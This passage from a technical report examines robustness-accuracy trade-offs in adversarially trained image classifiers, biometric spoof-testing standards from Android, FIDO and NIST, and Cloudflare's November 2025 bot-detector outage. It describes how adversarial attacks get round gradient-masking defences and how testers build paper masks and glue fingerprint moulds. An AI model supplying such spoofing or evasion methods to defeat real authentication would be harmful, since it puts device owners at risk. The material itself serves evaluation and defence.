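If some trade-off exists, an operator would like to choose where to stand on it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a training method, TRADES, that makes the choice a single number. They split the errors a model makes under attack into two groups. One contains the images it gets wrong anyway. The other contains images that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change can push them across. TRADES gives each group its own term and minimises

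*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *β* × max over *x*′ of *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)),

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the original image and *x*′ is any version of it within the limit. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the original and the attacked image, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger weight *β* (the paper writes it as 1/λ) gives more importance to robustness.

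Zhang and colleagues trained the same modest network on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. Five of them show the pattern:

| Weight *β* | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each point of ordinary accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is about 4.2 points between weights of 0.1 and 1, and about 1.1 points between 1 and 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same method raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The trade-off evidently depends on the task, so a figure from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

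### Whether photographs resemble the artificial dataset

Zhang and colleagues also describe a toy problem in which two classes alternate in stripes, each as wide as the largest change an attacker can make to an input. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly makes no errors on ordinary inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can push every input into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% accuracy with or without an attack. The trade-off arises here because the classes are closer together than the distance an attacker can move an input.

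In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real images are packed this tightly. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest pair was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and no test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. An attacker limited to changes of 0.031 can cover less than a sixth of either distance. The smallest gap in any of the four datasets was 0.094, among photographs of house numbers, after the researchers excluded three faulty examples.

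They then proved that if classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker can change each number by *r*. Their classifier chooses the class that contains the member nearest to the image. A change smaller than *r* leaves the image within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the answer stays correct. They concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and comes from current training methods.

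The classifier in the proof, however, needs to know every possible member of every class, including photographs that nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances measured in a finite dataset do not guarantee perfect results on all images. The gap between classes may be even weaker evidence than they suggest, because examples with thousands of features tend to be far apart whatever their class. If someone drew 60,000 examples from the artificial dataset above, any two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. That sample would look very well separated, although the trade-off in the underlying data is provable.

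Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for some data, but did not show that this applies to photographs. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can avoid the trade-off when the data are well separated. They did not fully show that photographs meet this condition, or how to train such a classifier.

Yang and colleagues have better support for their practical claim that the training methods of the time were inefficient. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model withstood attacks on 93% of the images it had trained on but only 44% of new ones. It had largely memorised how to resist attacks on particular images. Dropout, a standard remedy for memorisation, switches off random parts of the network during training. Adding it to TRADES (with a weight of 3) raised ordinary accuracy on the house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so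 the original design was not on the trade-off frontier. Dropout helped less with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where ordinary accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4.

### Defences that only stopped the search

Many early defences seemed to do much better than this, but most of them made the search for harmful changes fail without making the model more robust. For example, a defence might round every number in the image before passing it to the model. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so step 2 of the search finds no harmful direction and the attack stops, although harmful changes still exist.

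An adaptive attacker, who knows about the rounding, can get round it by replacing the staircase with a smooth approximation when calculating directions, by finding a harmful change on a similar undefended model and reusing it, or by trying random changes and keeping whatever works. *Obfuscated Gradients* applied attacks of this kind to defences from a leading 2018 conference. Zhang and colleagues list the results for five of these defences on CIFAR-10. Four had a robust accuracy of 9% or less at the usual limit, and the fifth had 15% at half that limit.

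The episode made it hard to trust robust accuracy figures measured by a defence's own inventors, since they chose the attack and its settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are improved versions of the search described above. The other two work differently, and one, Square Attack, makes random changes and needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it, because some models resist three of the attacks and fail badly against the fourth.

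AutoAttack usually gives lower robust accuracy than the tests it replaced. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.6% for their best TRADES model, while RobustBench, which runs AutoAttack on every entry, lists it at 53.1%. Several other proposed defences on RobustBench score below 2%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

However, a fixed test cannot be adaptive, so RobustBench flags scores that look unreliable and publishes a second column with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. Three entries, each of which adds a component to an existing robust model, show why the second column is needed. Two use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The third uses a block based on differential equations that is meant to steer disturbed inputs back to a stable state.

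| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions are improvements when measured by AutoAttack alone. But under an attack designed for the added component, each model does slightly worse than the original did without that component. These adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 2 to 7 points, a much smaller correction than in 2018.

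### The leading models and their cost

A model from Bartoldson and colleagues topped RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still lists it first. It correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% of attacked ones. The best adversarially trained model of 2018 on the same table scores 87.14% and 44.04%, so both figures improved over six years. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and someone may have built a better model without submitting it.

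The loss of accuracy is larger on harder datasets. The table below compares the leading robust models with the most accurate undefended ones, as compiled in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of tiny photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Dataset and limit | Leading robust model: ordinary accuracy | Leading robust model: robust accuracy | Best undefended model: ordinary accuracy |
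|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet model uses MeanSparse and was scored with AutoAttack alone. Given what happened to the other MeanSparse entries, its 62% score is probably a little too high.

These comparisons exaggerate how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best undefended models also have better designs and some were trained on far more data. Bunzel therefore compared 184 robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models lost 7.6 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches were approximate, and counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points. A robust model was more accurate than its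 counterpart in only two cases, by 0.4 points in each. Bunzel complains that papers on robust models seldom report this loss, so a company reading that a model is 84% accurate cannot tell whether the defence lowered its accuracy by two points or ten.

Combining the answers of a robust model and a normal one can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one such combination, MixedNUTS, has an ordinary accuracy of 83.08%, nearly eight points above the leading robust model, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. The operator has to run two networks on every image.

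Training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a model that sorts small images into ten categories. By the usual rule of thumb, training a language model that can write essays takes at most about 40 times as much, assuming 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some of the computation is avoidable. The same researchers trained a second model with 79 million parameters that is slightly more accurate under attack than an earlier leader with 267 million, and it needs less than a third of the computation to run. But their projections suggest that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation was used, and that reaching human performance with present methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

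The researchers suspected that the test itself might be responsible for part of that ceiling. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the leading model had misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer recognisably showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had made a horse, for example, look like something else. If the people had also classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the projected ceiling. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%.

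Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they knew what the study was about, but the result still complicates the argument from separation. The attacker can apparently turn a photograph into an image that people would assign to another class, even though no CIFAR-10 photograph of another class lies within the limit on changes. Some loss of robust accuracy would then be unavoidable at this limit. That would not explain the other 1,902 errors, which the model made on images that people could still recognise.

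### Pixel limits and real attackers

Researchers chose small pixel changes because they can be fairly sure that these don't change the correct answer, which makes the test easy to score. Real attackers have no reason to stay within the limit. To get a forbidden photograph past a filter, they can crop it, tilt it or add a border, any of which may change thousands of pixel values by far more than 8. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and shifts as other attacks and say that the right set of changes to defend against depends on the application. Yang and colleagues concede that limits of this type cover "only a small portion of the space of possible attacks".

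*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, surveys attacks and defences in computer vision and concludes that common robustness measures are poor indicators of how a system performs against real adversaries. It also argues that attackers have a computing advantage, because they can often generate harmful images with little computation while defenders have to train against them. Testing more kinds of change would help somewhat. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes measuring the size of a change in three ways (the largest change to any pixel value, the sum of all changes, and straight-line distance) and argues that this exposes failures that a single limit hides. All three still limit changes to pixel values, so tests that use them would also not cover a tilted photograph.

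The test is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it gives the attacker complete knowledge of the model, which an outsider seldom has. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not see inside the defended model and had to prepare the images on a different, undefended one. Against this attacker, a TRADES model with 88.6% ordinary accuracy classified 87.6% of images correctly, compared with 49.1% when the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. When the attacker prepared the images on another robust model, accuracy was 70.1%, so an outsider's success depends heavily on having a good substitute model.

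In RobustBench, an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, but real attackers may want a more specific result. The attackers who fooled Ant Group's facial recognition, for example, had to pass as particular customers. Evidence from actual incidents is thin, however, as the survey by Grosse and colleagues showed.

Whether the defence is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks happen. In the same table, the undefended CIFAR-10 model is 1.1 points more accurate than the leading robust model on ordinary images and 73.7 points less accurate on attacked ones, so the robust model gives more correct answers overall only if at least 1.5% of all images are attacks. Against the best undefended model, assuming that it also fails on every attacked image, the threshold is 7.3%. Few services face attack rates anywhere near that. But a successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary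 mistake. If it does 100 times as much harm, the thresholds fall to about one image in 6,700 and one in 1,300. An operator facing attackers who crop and tilt images would have to measure the accuracy gap under those attacks instead of using the 73.7-point figure.

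## Face and fingerprint unlock: one specification for convenience and security

A phone that unlocks with a face or fingerprint runs a classifier with two outputs, "owner" and "someone else". The owner enrols by giving samples, and the phone compares a new sample with them at each unlock. Google sets requirements that a phone must meet to be called Android-compatible. In 2015, Google recommended that fingerprint sensors reject the owner no more than 10% of the time and unlock within a second, according to Biometric Update's *Google updates Android 6.0 requirements for fingerprint sensors*. Android's current Compatibility Definition, for version 17, makes much the same recommendations and also sets mandatory limits on how often a phone may unlock for a fake face or fingerprint.

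### Strangers, owners and fakes

Phone makers measure three error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts by random strangers, using their own face or finger, that unlock the phone. The false rejection rate is the share of the owner's attempts that fail. The spoof acceptance rate is the share of attempts with a prepared fake, such as a mask or a moulded fingerprint, that succeed.

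The phone scores how closely each sample matches and unlocks if the score is above a threshold. An invented fingerprint sensor shows what happens when its maker raises the threshold:

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Owner rejected | Moulds accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 60% |
| Medium | 1 in 50,000 | 3% | 59% |
| High | 1 in 1,000,000 | 12% | 53% |

Raising the threshold from low to high cuts the number of strangers accepted to a thousandth but rejects the owner 12 times as often. It has little effect on how many moulds are accepted, because a mould copies the owner's ridges and scores nearly as well as the real finger. To stop moulds, the sensor has to detect that they are not skin. Another sensor that can do this might accept only 1% of moulds but have the same figures for strangers and owners, so a buyer who saw only those figures could not tell the two sensors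 apart.

NIST's login guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), note that designers usually choose a threshold that keeps strangers out, since a rejected owner can often try again or use another method. The Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that the error rates for strangers and owners describe random inputs and reveal little about resistance to an active attacker, so Google introduced separate measures for fakes and mimicry in Android 8.1. People still confuse these measures. Biometric Update's headline *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication* (2018) presented the 7% limit for fakes and mimicry as a false acceptance rate (FAR), which would mean that a phone could open for about one stranger in 14.

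### Android's three classes

Android sorts face and fingerprint systems into three classes, mainly by how many fakes they accept and how well they protect their data from other software on the phone. It also separates easy fakes (Level A) from harder ones (Level B). *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login technology, uses the same labels. A layperson can make a Level A fake, such as a photo from social media to show the camera, within a day. A Level B fake, such as a paper mask or a gelatine fingerprint, takes some skill and up to a week.

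| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted | under 0.002% | under 0.002% | under 0.002% |
| All fakes accepted | up to 7% | up to 20% | up to 30% |
| Level A fakes accepted | up to 7% | up to 20% | up to 30% |
| Level B fakes accepted | up to 20% | up to 30% | up to 40% |
| Any single kind of fake accepted | up to 40% | up to 40% | up to 40% |
| Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
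| Can confirm the user's identity to apps | yes | yes | no |
| Can unlock an app's cryptographic keys | yes | no | no |

Android's *Biometrics* explains that all three classes may unlock the screen. Apps cannot use a Class 1 system at all, and only Class 3 can release the keys that some apps use to authorise payments. A manufacturer whose customers want to log in to their bank with a fingerprint therefore has a commercial reason to pass the test for fakes.

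The limits on accepting strangers and fakes are mandatory, while the 10% limit on rejecting the owner is only strongly recommended. This reverses the priorities of the practitioners described earlier, who had targets for accuracy but none for security. A likely reason is that owners notice at once when a phone rejects them, and complain or buy another brand, but can't tell how well it would resist a mask.

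### Paper masks and wood glue

The test for fakes begins with a search for the conditions in which a fake unlocks the phone most reliably. According to Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, testers of a face system photograph the enrolled person, print the picture and cut out the face. They bend the paper at the cheeks to imitate depth and cut holes for their own eyes, in case the phone checks for blinking. They then hold the mask 20 to 80 cm from the phone and move it up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees. They may also change the lighting or smudge the lens.

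Testers repeat this search for each kind of fake and then count successes from the best position. With *E* enrolled people (at least ten) and *U* attempts on each (also at least ten), the rate is

spoof acceptance rate = total successful unlocks/(*U* × *E*).

A fake counts only if it would unlock the phone with the detection of fakes switched off. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass the test by using bad masks. The total excludes attempts in which the phone cannot capture enough data to compare.

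Android recommends a margin of error of five percentage points. According to its table, this takes 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours of testing for ten people. With that margin, a measured rate of 7% could mean a true rate from 2% to 12%, so a phone that just qualifies for Class 3 may belong in Class 2. The margin is cautious, because 385 independent attempts would give a margin of about 2.5 points at a rate near 7%. But repeated attempts with one mask on one person are not independent, so some caution is reasonable.

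### The chance that an attacker gets in

A phone in Class 3, the top class, may accept up to 7% of fakes and almost 0.002% of strangers (one in 50,000), a ratio of 3,500 to 1. These are limits, and a particular phone may do much better on either. Still, the error rate for strangers, the average case, is a poor guide to the error rate for fakes, the worst case.

The 7% is an average over different kinds of fake, and an attacker will use the kind that works best. Android allows any one kind to succeed up to 40% of the time, so the worst permitted ratio is 20,000 to 1. For Class 3, Android strongly recommends, but does not require, that no single kind exceed 7%.

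Attackers can also try more than once. Android requires phones in Classes 1 and 2 to ask for the PIN, password or a Class 3 biometric after three failed attempts. Class 3 phones are exempt and may allow up to 20 failures. Suppose each attempt with a fake succeeds at the highest overall rate allowed for the phone's class, and attempts are independent. An attacker would then have a 49% chance of unlocking a Class 2 phone within three attempts and a 77% chance of unlocking a Class 3 phone within 20. A stranger without a fake would have a 0.04% chance in 20 attempts. Manufacturers may allow fewer attempts, and a bad mould may fail every time. But limiting the success rate per attempt does not protect an owner much unless the number of attempts is also strictly limited.

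### The ISO measures

Averaging over kinds of fake can also rank a less secure system above a more secure one. The international standard 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2023) compares two systems tested on ten kinds of fake. One detects every example of nine kinds but none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other detects 85% of each kind. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind can always get into the first system. Because of the 40% limit on any single kind, that system would not qualify even for Android's Class 1, whereas the second could qualify for Class 2.

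The standard applies to what it calls presentation attacks, in which someone holds a fake up to the sensor. It measures the fake detector separately from the whole system:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector takes for real.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real faces or fingers that the detector takes for fakes.
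- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes that get through both the detector and the matching step. It is equivalent to Android's spoof acceptance rate.

In a worked example by the vendor ID R&D, the fake detector wrongly rejects 420 of 10,000 real samples (a BPCER of 4.2%), and the matching step rejects another five. Of 1,000 fakes, four fool the detector (an APCER of 0.4%), and three of those also match the owner (an IAPAR of 0.3%). The detector therefore causes nearly all the wrongful rejections, so its threshold, which is separate from the matching threshold, trades convenience against resistance to fakes.

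A phone that never opened would have a perfect IAPAR. The 2023 edition of the standard added the relative IAPAR, which is the sum of the IAPAR and the false rejection rate. It is 4.25% + 0.3% = 4.55% in the example and 100% for the phone that never opens. The sum treats rejecting an owner as equally bad as accepting a fake, which few banks would agree with, so it is more useful for identifying an unusable system than for choosing between good ones.

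### NIST and FIDO requirements

NIST and FIDO both use a 7% figure for fakes, but they mean different things by it. The table compares Android's top class with NIST's guidelines and FIDO's strictest level for devices, BioLevel 2+.

| | Android Class 3 | NIST | FIDO BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted | under 1 in 50,000 | at most 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| Owner rejected | under 10%, recommended | under 5%, recommended | under 5% |
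| Fakes accepted | up to 7% overall, 40% for any one kind | under 7%, recommended | up to 7% for each kind |

The rates for strangers are not exactly comparable, because NIST counts single comparisons and FIDO counts whole unlock attempts, which may include several comparisons. NIST requires its limit to hold for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance, so a system with a good average still fails if its error rate for one group is too high.

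FIDO's laboratories make 14 kinds of fake for each of 15 people and try each fake ten times, which takes 210 handmade objects and 2,100 attempts. At most ten of the 150 attempts with each kind may succeed. A phone that accepted one kind 40% of the time would fail this test but could still be in Android's Class 3.

Testing strangers is much cheaper, because the laboratory can record everyone once and let software compare each person with all the others. If no comparison produces a false match, the true rate is probably below three divided by the number of comparisons. The 25 people in FIDO's smaller test form 300 pairs, enough to support a limit of 1%. The 245 in its larger test form 29,890 pairs, enough for about 1 in 10,000. (FIDO's table and its text disagree about which levels have the stricter limit. The figures here follow the table, which fits these test sizes.)

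NIST is more lenient about fakes in one respect, because its 7% limit is only a recommendation. But it requires fake detection for faces, bans voice recognition for logging in, and allows a face or fingerprint only in combination with a physical device. A system must start imposing delays after five consecutive failures and shut off biometric login after 50, but these limits rise to 10 and 100 if it has adequate fake detection. At a 7% success rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 52% chance of getting in, so the extra attempts help owners but remove some of the protection that fake detection adds.

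NIST's 2024 draft recommended that systems accept no more than 15% of fakes, but did not require them to detect fakes. Meier, commenting for the face-recognition company FaceTec, urged NIST to require detection and an acceptance rate of zero. No test can establish a rate of zero, because even if 2,100 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be about 0.14%. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* (2023) relayed the view that Android's 7% limit for a "strong" system is too lax and should be closer to 1%. A limit of 1% seems achievable for at least some products. In 2025 a fingerprint sensor from the Taiwanese company Elan accepted under 1% of fakes in 2,100 attempts and rejected its owners 3.6% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*.

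### Why these measurements work

Security is easier to measure for phone unlocking than for most machine-learning systems. The task is narrow, and it is clear whether an attack succeeded because the phone either opens or stays locked. The attacker usually needs physical possession of the phone and a copy of the owner's face or fingerprint, and can make only a few attempts. Laboratories can repeat each other's tests because the fakes are physical objects made from known materials. Android's list for fingerprints includes Knox gelatin, latex paint and Elmer's wood glue.

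Google and the FIDO Alliance also act on the test results. Google withholds access to apps and keys from weaker systems. FIDO requires certified face or fingerprint components in login devices at its higher levels, and publishes certified levels so that other companies can set their own rules. FIDO Alliance's *Biometric Component Certification Process and Requirements* gives the example of a service that treats checking an account balance differently from transferring money. These privileges depend on attacks that testers carried out, unlike the student bonuses at Klagenfurt, which depended on scanner warnings. Manufacturers plausibly improved their sensors because of these privileges, but there is no comparison group of phones without them.

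### New fakes and injected video

Testing against known fakes does not show how well a system will reject new ones. ISO/IEC points out that age, thickness, moisture and mixing ratios all affect how well a fake fingerprint works, so current materials alone could yield tens of thousands of kinds. Even a test with hundreds of thousands of attempts would not predict the error rate for the next new material. FIDO tests only Levels A and B, which leaves out silicone masks and other fakes that take expertise to make. Android acknowledges that its face test omits attacks that do not copy the owner's face, such as patterns of LEDs, and says that future research may well find some that work.

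An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a recorded or computer-generated video directly into the software. An injected video has no paper edge or screen glare that would reveal it as a fake. FIDO added deepfake videos to its tests in 2023, but the tester shows them to the camera, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes injection attacks. Android addresses them with a design requirement instead of an error rate. In Classes 2 and 3, even an attacker who has taken over the operating system must not be able to insert false data.

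That protection is much harder to provide when a bank checks a new customer's face over the internet, because the attacker may own the phone or computer at the other end. For these remote checks, FIDO allows a system to accept at most 7% of each kind of fake and 4% of fakes overall. For injected video, however, it only requires the vendor to document its defences and the laboratory to review the document. A system can shine random colours on the face or ask for an unexpected phrase, which a prepared video would not match. FIDO expects these measures to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers, and they are presumably weaker against software that can alter a face in real time.

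Tests for injection are now appearing. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, announced that its product had passed a laboratory test against the European specification CEN TS 18099. ISO/IEC's proposed *Biometric data injection attack detection* would be a separate international standard. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, expanded its criteria in July 2026 to cover injection. NIST's login guidelines recommend checking that the sensor and the device are genuine, but they set no limit on the share of injected videos that may succeed, so a service can follow them without anyone having measured that share.

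## Cloudflare's outage of November 2025: a bot detector that stopped web traffic

On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot detector took many websites offline for much of three hours, and they had no fallback. Cloudflare relays traffic between visitors and websites and filters out attacks. It estimates that about 20% of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). No attacker caused the outage. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), traced it to a routine database change.

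### From a database permission to a crash

The bot detector is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. Cloudflare's customers write rules that use the score, for instance to block requests that look automated. The model calculates the score from traits of the request, called features, and a configuration file lists which features to use. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every server in its network.

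The fault developed in four steps (all times are UTC):

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the database's permissions so that queries could run under individual accounts instead of a shared one. They wanted tighter control over what each query could do.
2. The new permissions made a second set of tables visible. The query behind the feature file did not specify which database it wanted, so it now returned duplicate rows.
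3. The longer file exceeded a limit of 200 features. Cloudflare's proxy, the software that routes traffic, reserves memory for the features in advance, and the limit stops it from using too much. The model normally used about 60.
4. The newer version of the proxy had no way of handling a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page.

Prince wrote that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. Either the duplication was worse than that or the file held more rows than the 60 features in use.

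Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time. A query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so the network could fail or recover with each new file. Internal faults seldom behave like this, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to go down, so the engineers suspected a deliberate flood of traffic. Updating the database gradually had made the fault harder to diagnose, because each new file still went to the whole network at once.

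An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, but the engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

### Errors from one proxy and wrong scores from the other

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one. The bad file caused the new proxy to return errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which marks it as automated. Customers on the old proxy who used the score to block bots would therefore have blocked people too, while those who did not use it noticed nothing.

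Prince's chart of the outage counts only responses with status codes in the 500s. Deliberate blocks usually carry a code in the 400s, so the chart probably leaves out the people who were blocked because of the old proxy's bot scores. Counting only the attacks that got through would be just as misleading, because a crashed proxy lets none through.

Cloudflare's other products failed in different ways. Access, which checks people's identity before they can use a company's internal applications, refused most new logins but let nobody in unchecked. Email Security kept delivering mail but caught spam less accurately because it had lost one of its sources on senders' reputations. Turnstile, which tests whether visitors are human, did not load. Cloudflare used Turnstile on the login page of its control panel, so most customers could not log in to change their settings.

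### Failing open and failing closed

Email Security came close to failing open, which lets traffic through unchecked, while Access and the new proxy failed closed and stopped it. With the old proxy, the outcome depended on each customer's rules.

A rough calculation shows when each is cheaper. Let *b* be the share of requests that are harmful, *h* the damage from one harmful request that gets through, and *v* the value of serving one legitimate request. If the working filter would have caught every harmful request, then while it is broken

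- failing open costs *b* × *h* per request, on average;
- failing closed costs (1 − *b*) × *v*.

If one request in 100 is harmful, failing open does less damage than failing closed unless a harmful request does more than 99 times as much damage as a lost legitimate one. A program that copies a shop's prices probably does less damage than that, but an intruder in a payroll system could easily do more. This supports letting a bot detector fail open and Access fail closed. However, *b* may rise once attackers notice that the filter is down, and an attacker who can break the filter can choose when it fails. Cloudflare lets customers choose either behaviour for Workers, the small programs they run on its network, and recommends failing closed for those that are critical to security.

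Cloudflare concluded that its bot detector should have failed open. Its *Code Orange* (2025), a plan from the following month, identified two places where better error handling would probably have spared customers. The software that read the file could have used safe default values, which at worst would have meant losing the model's latest adjustments. The proxy could also have passed traffic with an acceptable score when the bot detector failed.

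Failing closed left some sites more exposed than they would have been if the bot detector alone had failed open. To get back online, some customers routed their traffic around Cloudflare and so lost all its filtering. That included the bot scores and the web application firewall, which blocks common attacks such as database commands typed into a web form. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several prominent sites seemed to have bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. One company he was working with saw a huge rise in log entries and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. Turner did not report any break-ins.

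### Minutes of error budget

Prince says the failures began at 11:20, which was 190 minutes before 14:30. A 99.9% availability target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime a month, so if all traffic failed throughout, the outage used about 4.4 months' allowance. However, Prince's timeline puts the first errors on customers' traffic at 11:28, and Cloudflare's December plan gives the outage's length as about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the difference. A second outage, on 5 December 2025, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the network's web traffic.

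| Outage and method of counting | Minutes | Share of traffic failing | Months of allowance at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| November, from 11:20 | 190 | 100% (assumed) | 4.4 |
| November, from 11:28 | 182 | 100% (assumed) | 4.2 |
| November, Cloudflare's later figure | 130 | 100% (assumed) | 3.0 |
| December, whole network | 25 | 28% | 0.16 |
| December, one affected customer | 25 | 100% | 0.58 |

The November rows are upper limits for the network as a whole, because the failures were intermittent at first and some customers on the old proxy lost no traffic. Prince wrote only that most core traffic stopped. The December rows differ greatly depending on whether availability is measured across the whole network or for an affected customer. Cloudflare could have met a monthly target of 99.9% for its network despite that outage, but an affected customer had more than half of the month's allowed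 downtime in one morning.

### Fast updates and staged release

Cloudflare sent the feature file everywhere within minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. It released software much more cautiously. A new version went first to employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Cloudflare's systems could reverse the release automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and could reach 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare admitted in its December plan that such speed is useful but "rarely necessary".

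A staged rollout might have made the effects of the November fault almost unnoticeable. The automated test detected a problem three minutes after the first customer errors. If the bad file had reached only 1% of traffic and Cloudflare had withdrawn it at that point, the loss would have equalled less than two seconds of a full outage. This assumes the test would have detected a fault affecting so little traffic, which is not certain.

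Staging also delays updates. If each file spent half an hour in testing, most of the network would be fighting bots with half-hour-old information. This delay is probably tolerable for a bot detector, but it matters more when attackers are already exploiting a newly published flaw.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the December outage began while engineers were protecting customers from a critical flaw of this kind in React, a popular tool for building websites. They increased the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, and released this change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off. They did this through the configuration system that reaches every server in seconds, because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic.

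The engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Nobody had ever applied it to a rule of this type, and doing so exposed a programming error that had been in the old proxy for years. The new proxy, which had failed in November, was unaffected. After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to add more kill switches and to release configuration changes in stages. Staged release would probably have contained the December fault, but it was not finished. Rapid release did help with the repair, since traffic recovered within about a minute after the engineers reversed the change.

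Cloudflare's own security also delayed the repairs. In both incidents, access controls kept engineers from tools they needed, and some internal systems relied on others that were down. Cloudflare has since built backup access routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff took part in an emergency drill on 7 April 2026. An intruder could also use these routes, so they presumably need careful guarding.

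Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, through a system that monitors for errors and reverses bad changes automatically. If the proxy receives a file it cannot read, it should keep using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". If there is no good file, it fails open or closed, depending on the product. For a bot detector, failing stale seems better than failing open or closed, because a file still catches most of the same bots five minutes later. Cloudflare also set additional service-level objectives for all its services.

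It is too early to tell how well the changes work. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) reported two smaller faults in June. One was a hardware failure that affected traffic through Dallas for 20 minutes, which is little evidence about staged configuration. The other, a problem with some websites' security certificates, was the second of its kind in a week, so Cloudflare had not prevented a recurrence.

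### The CrowdStrike precedent

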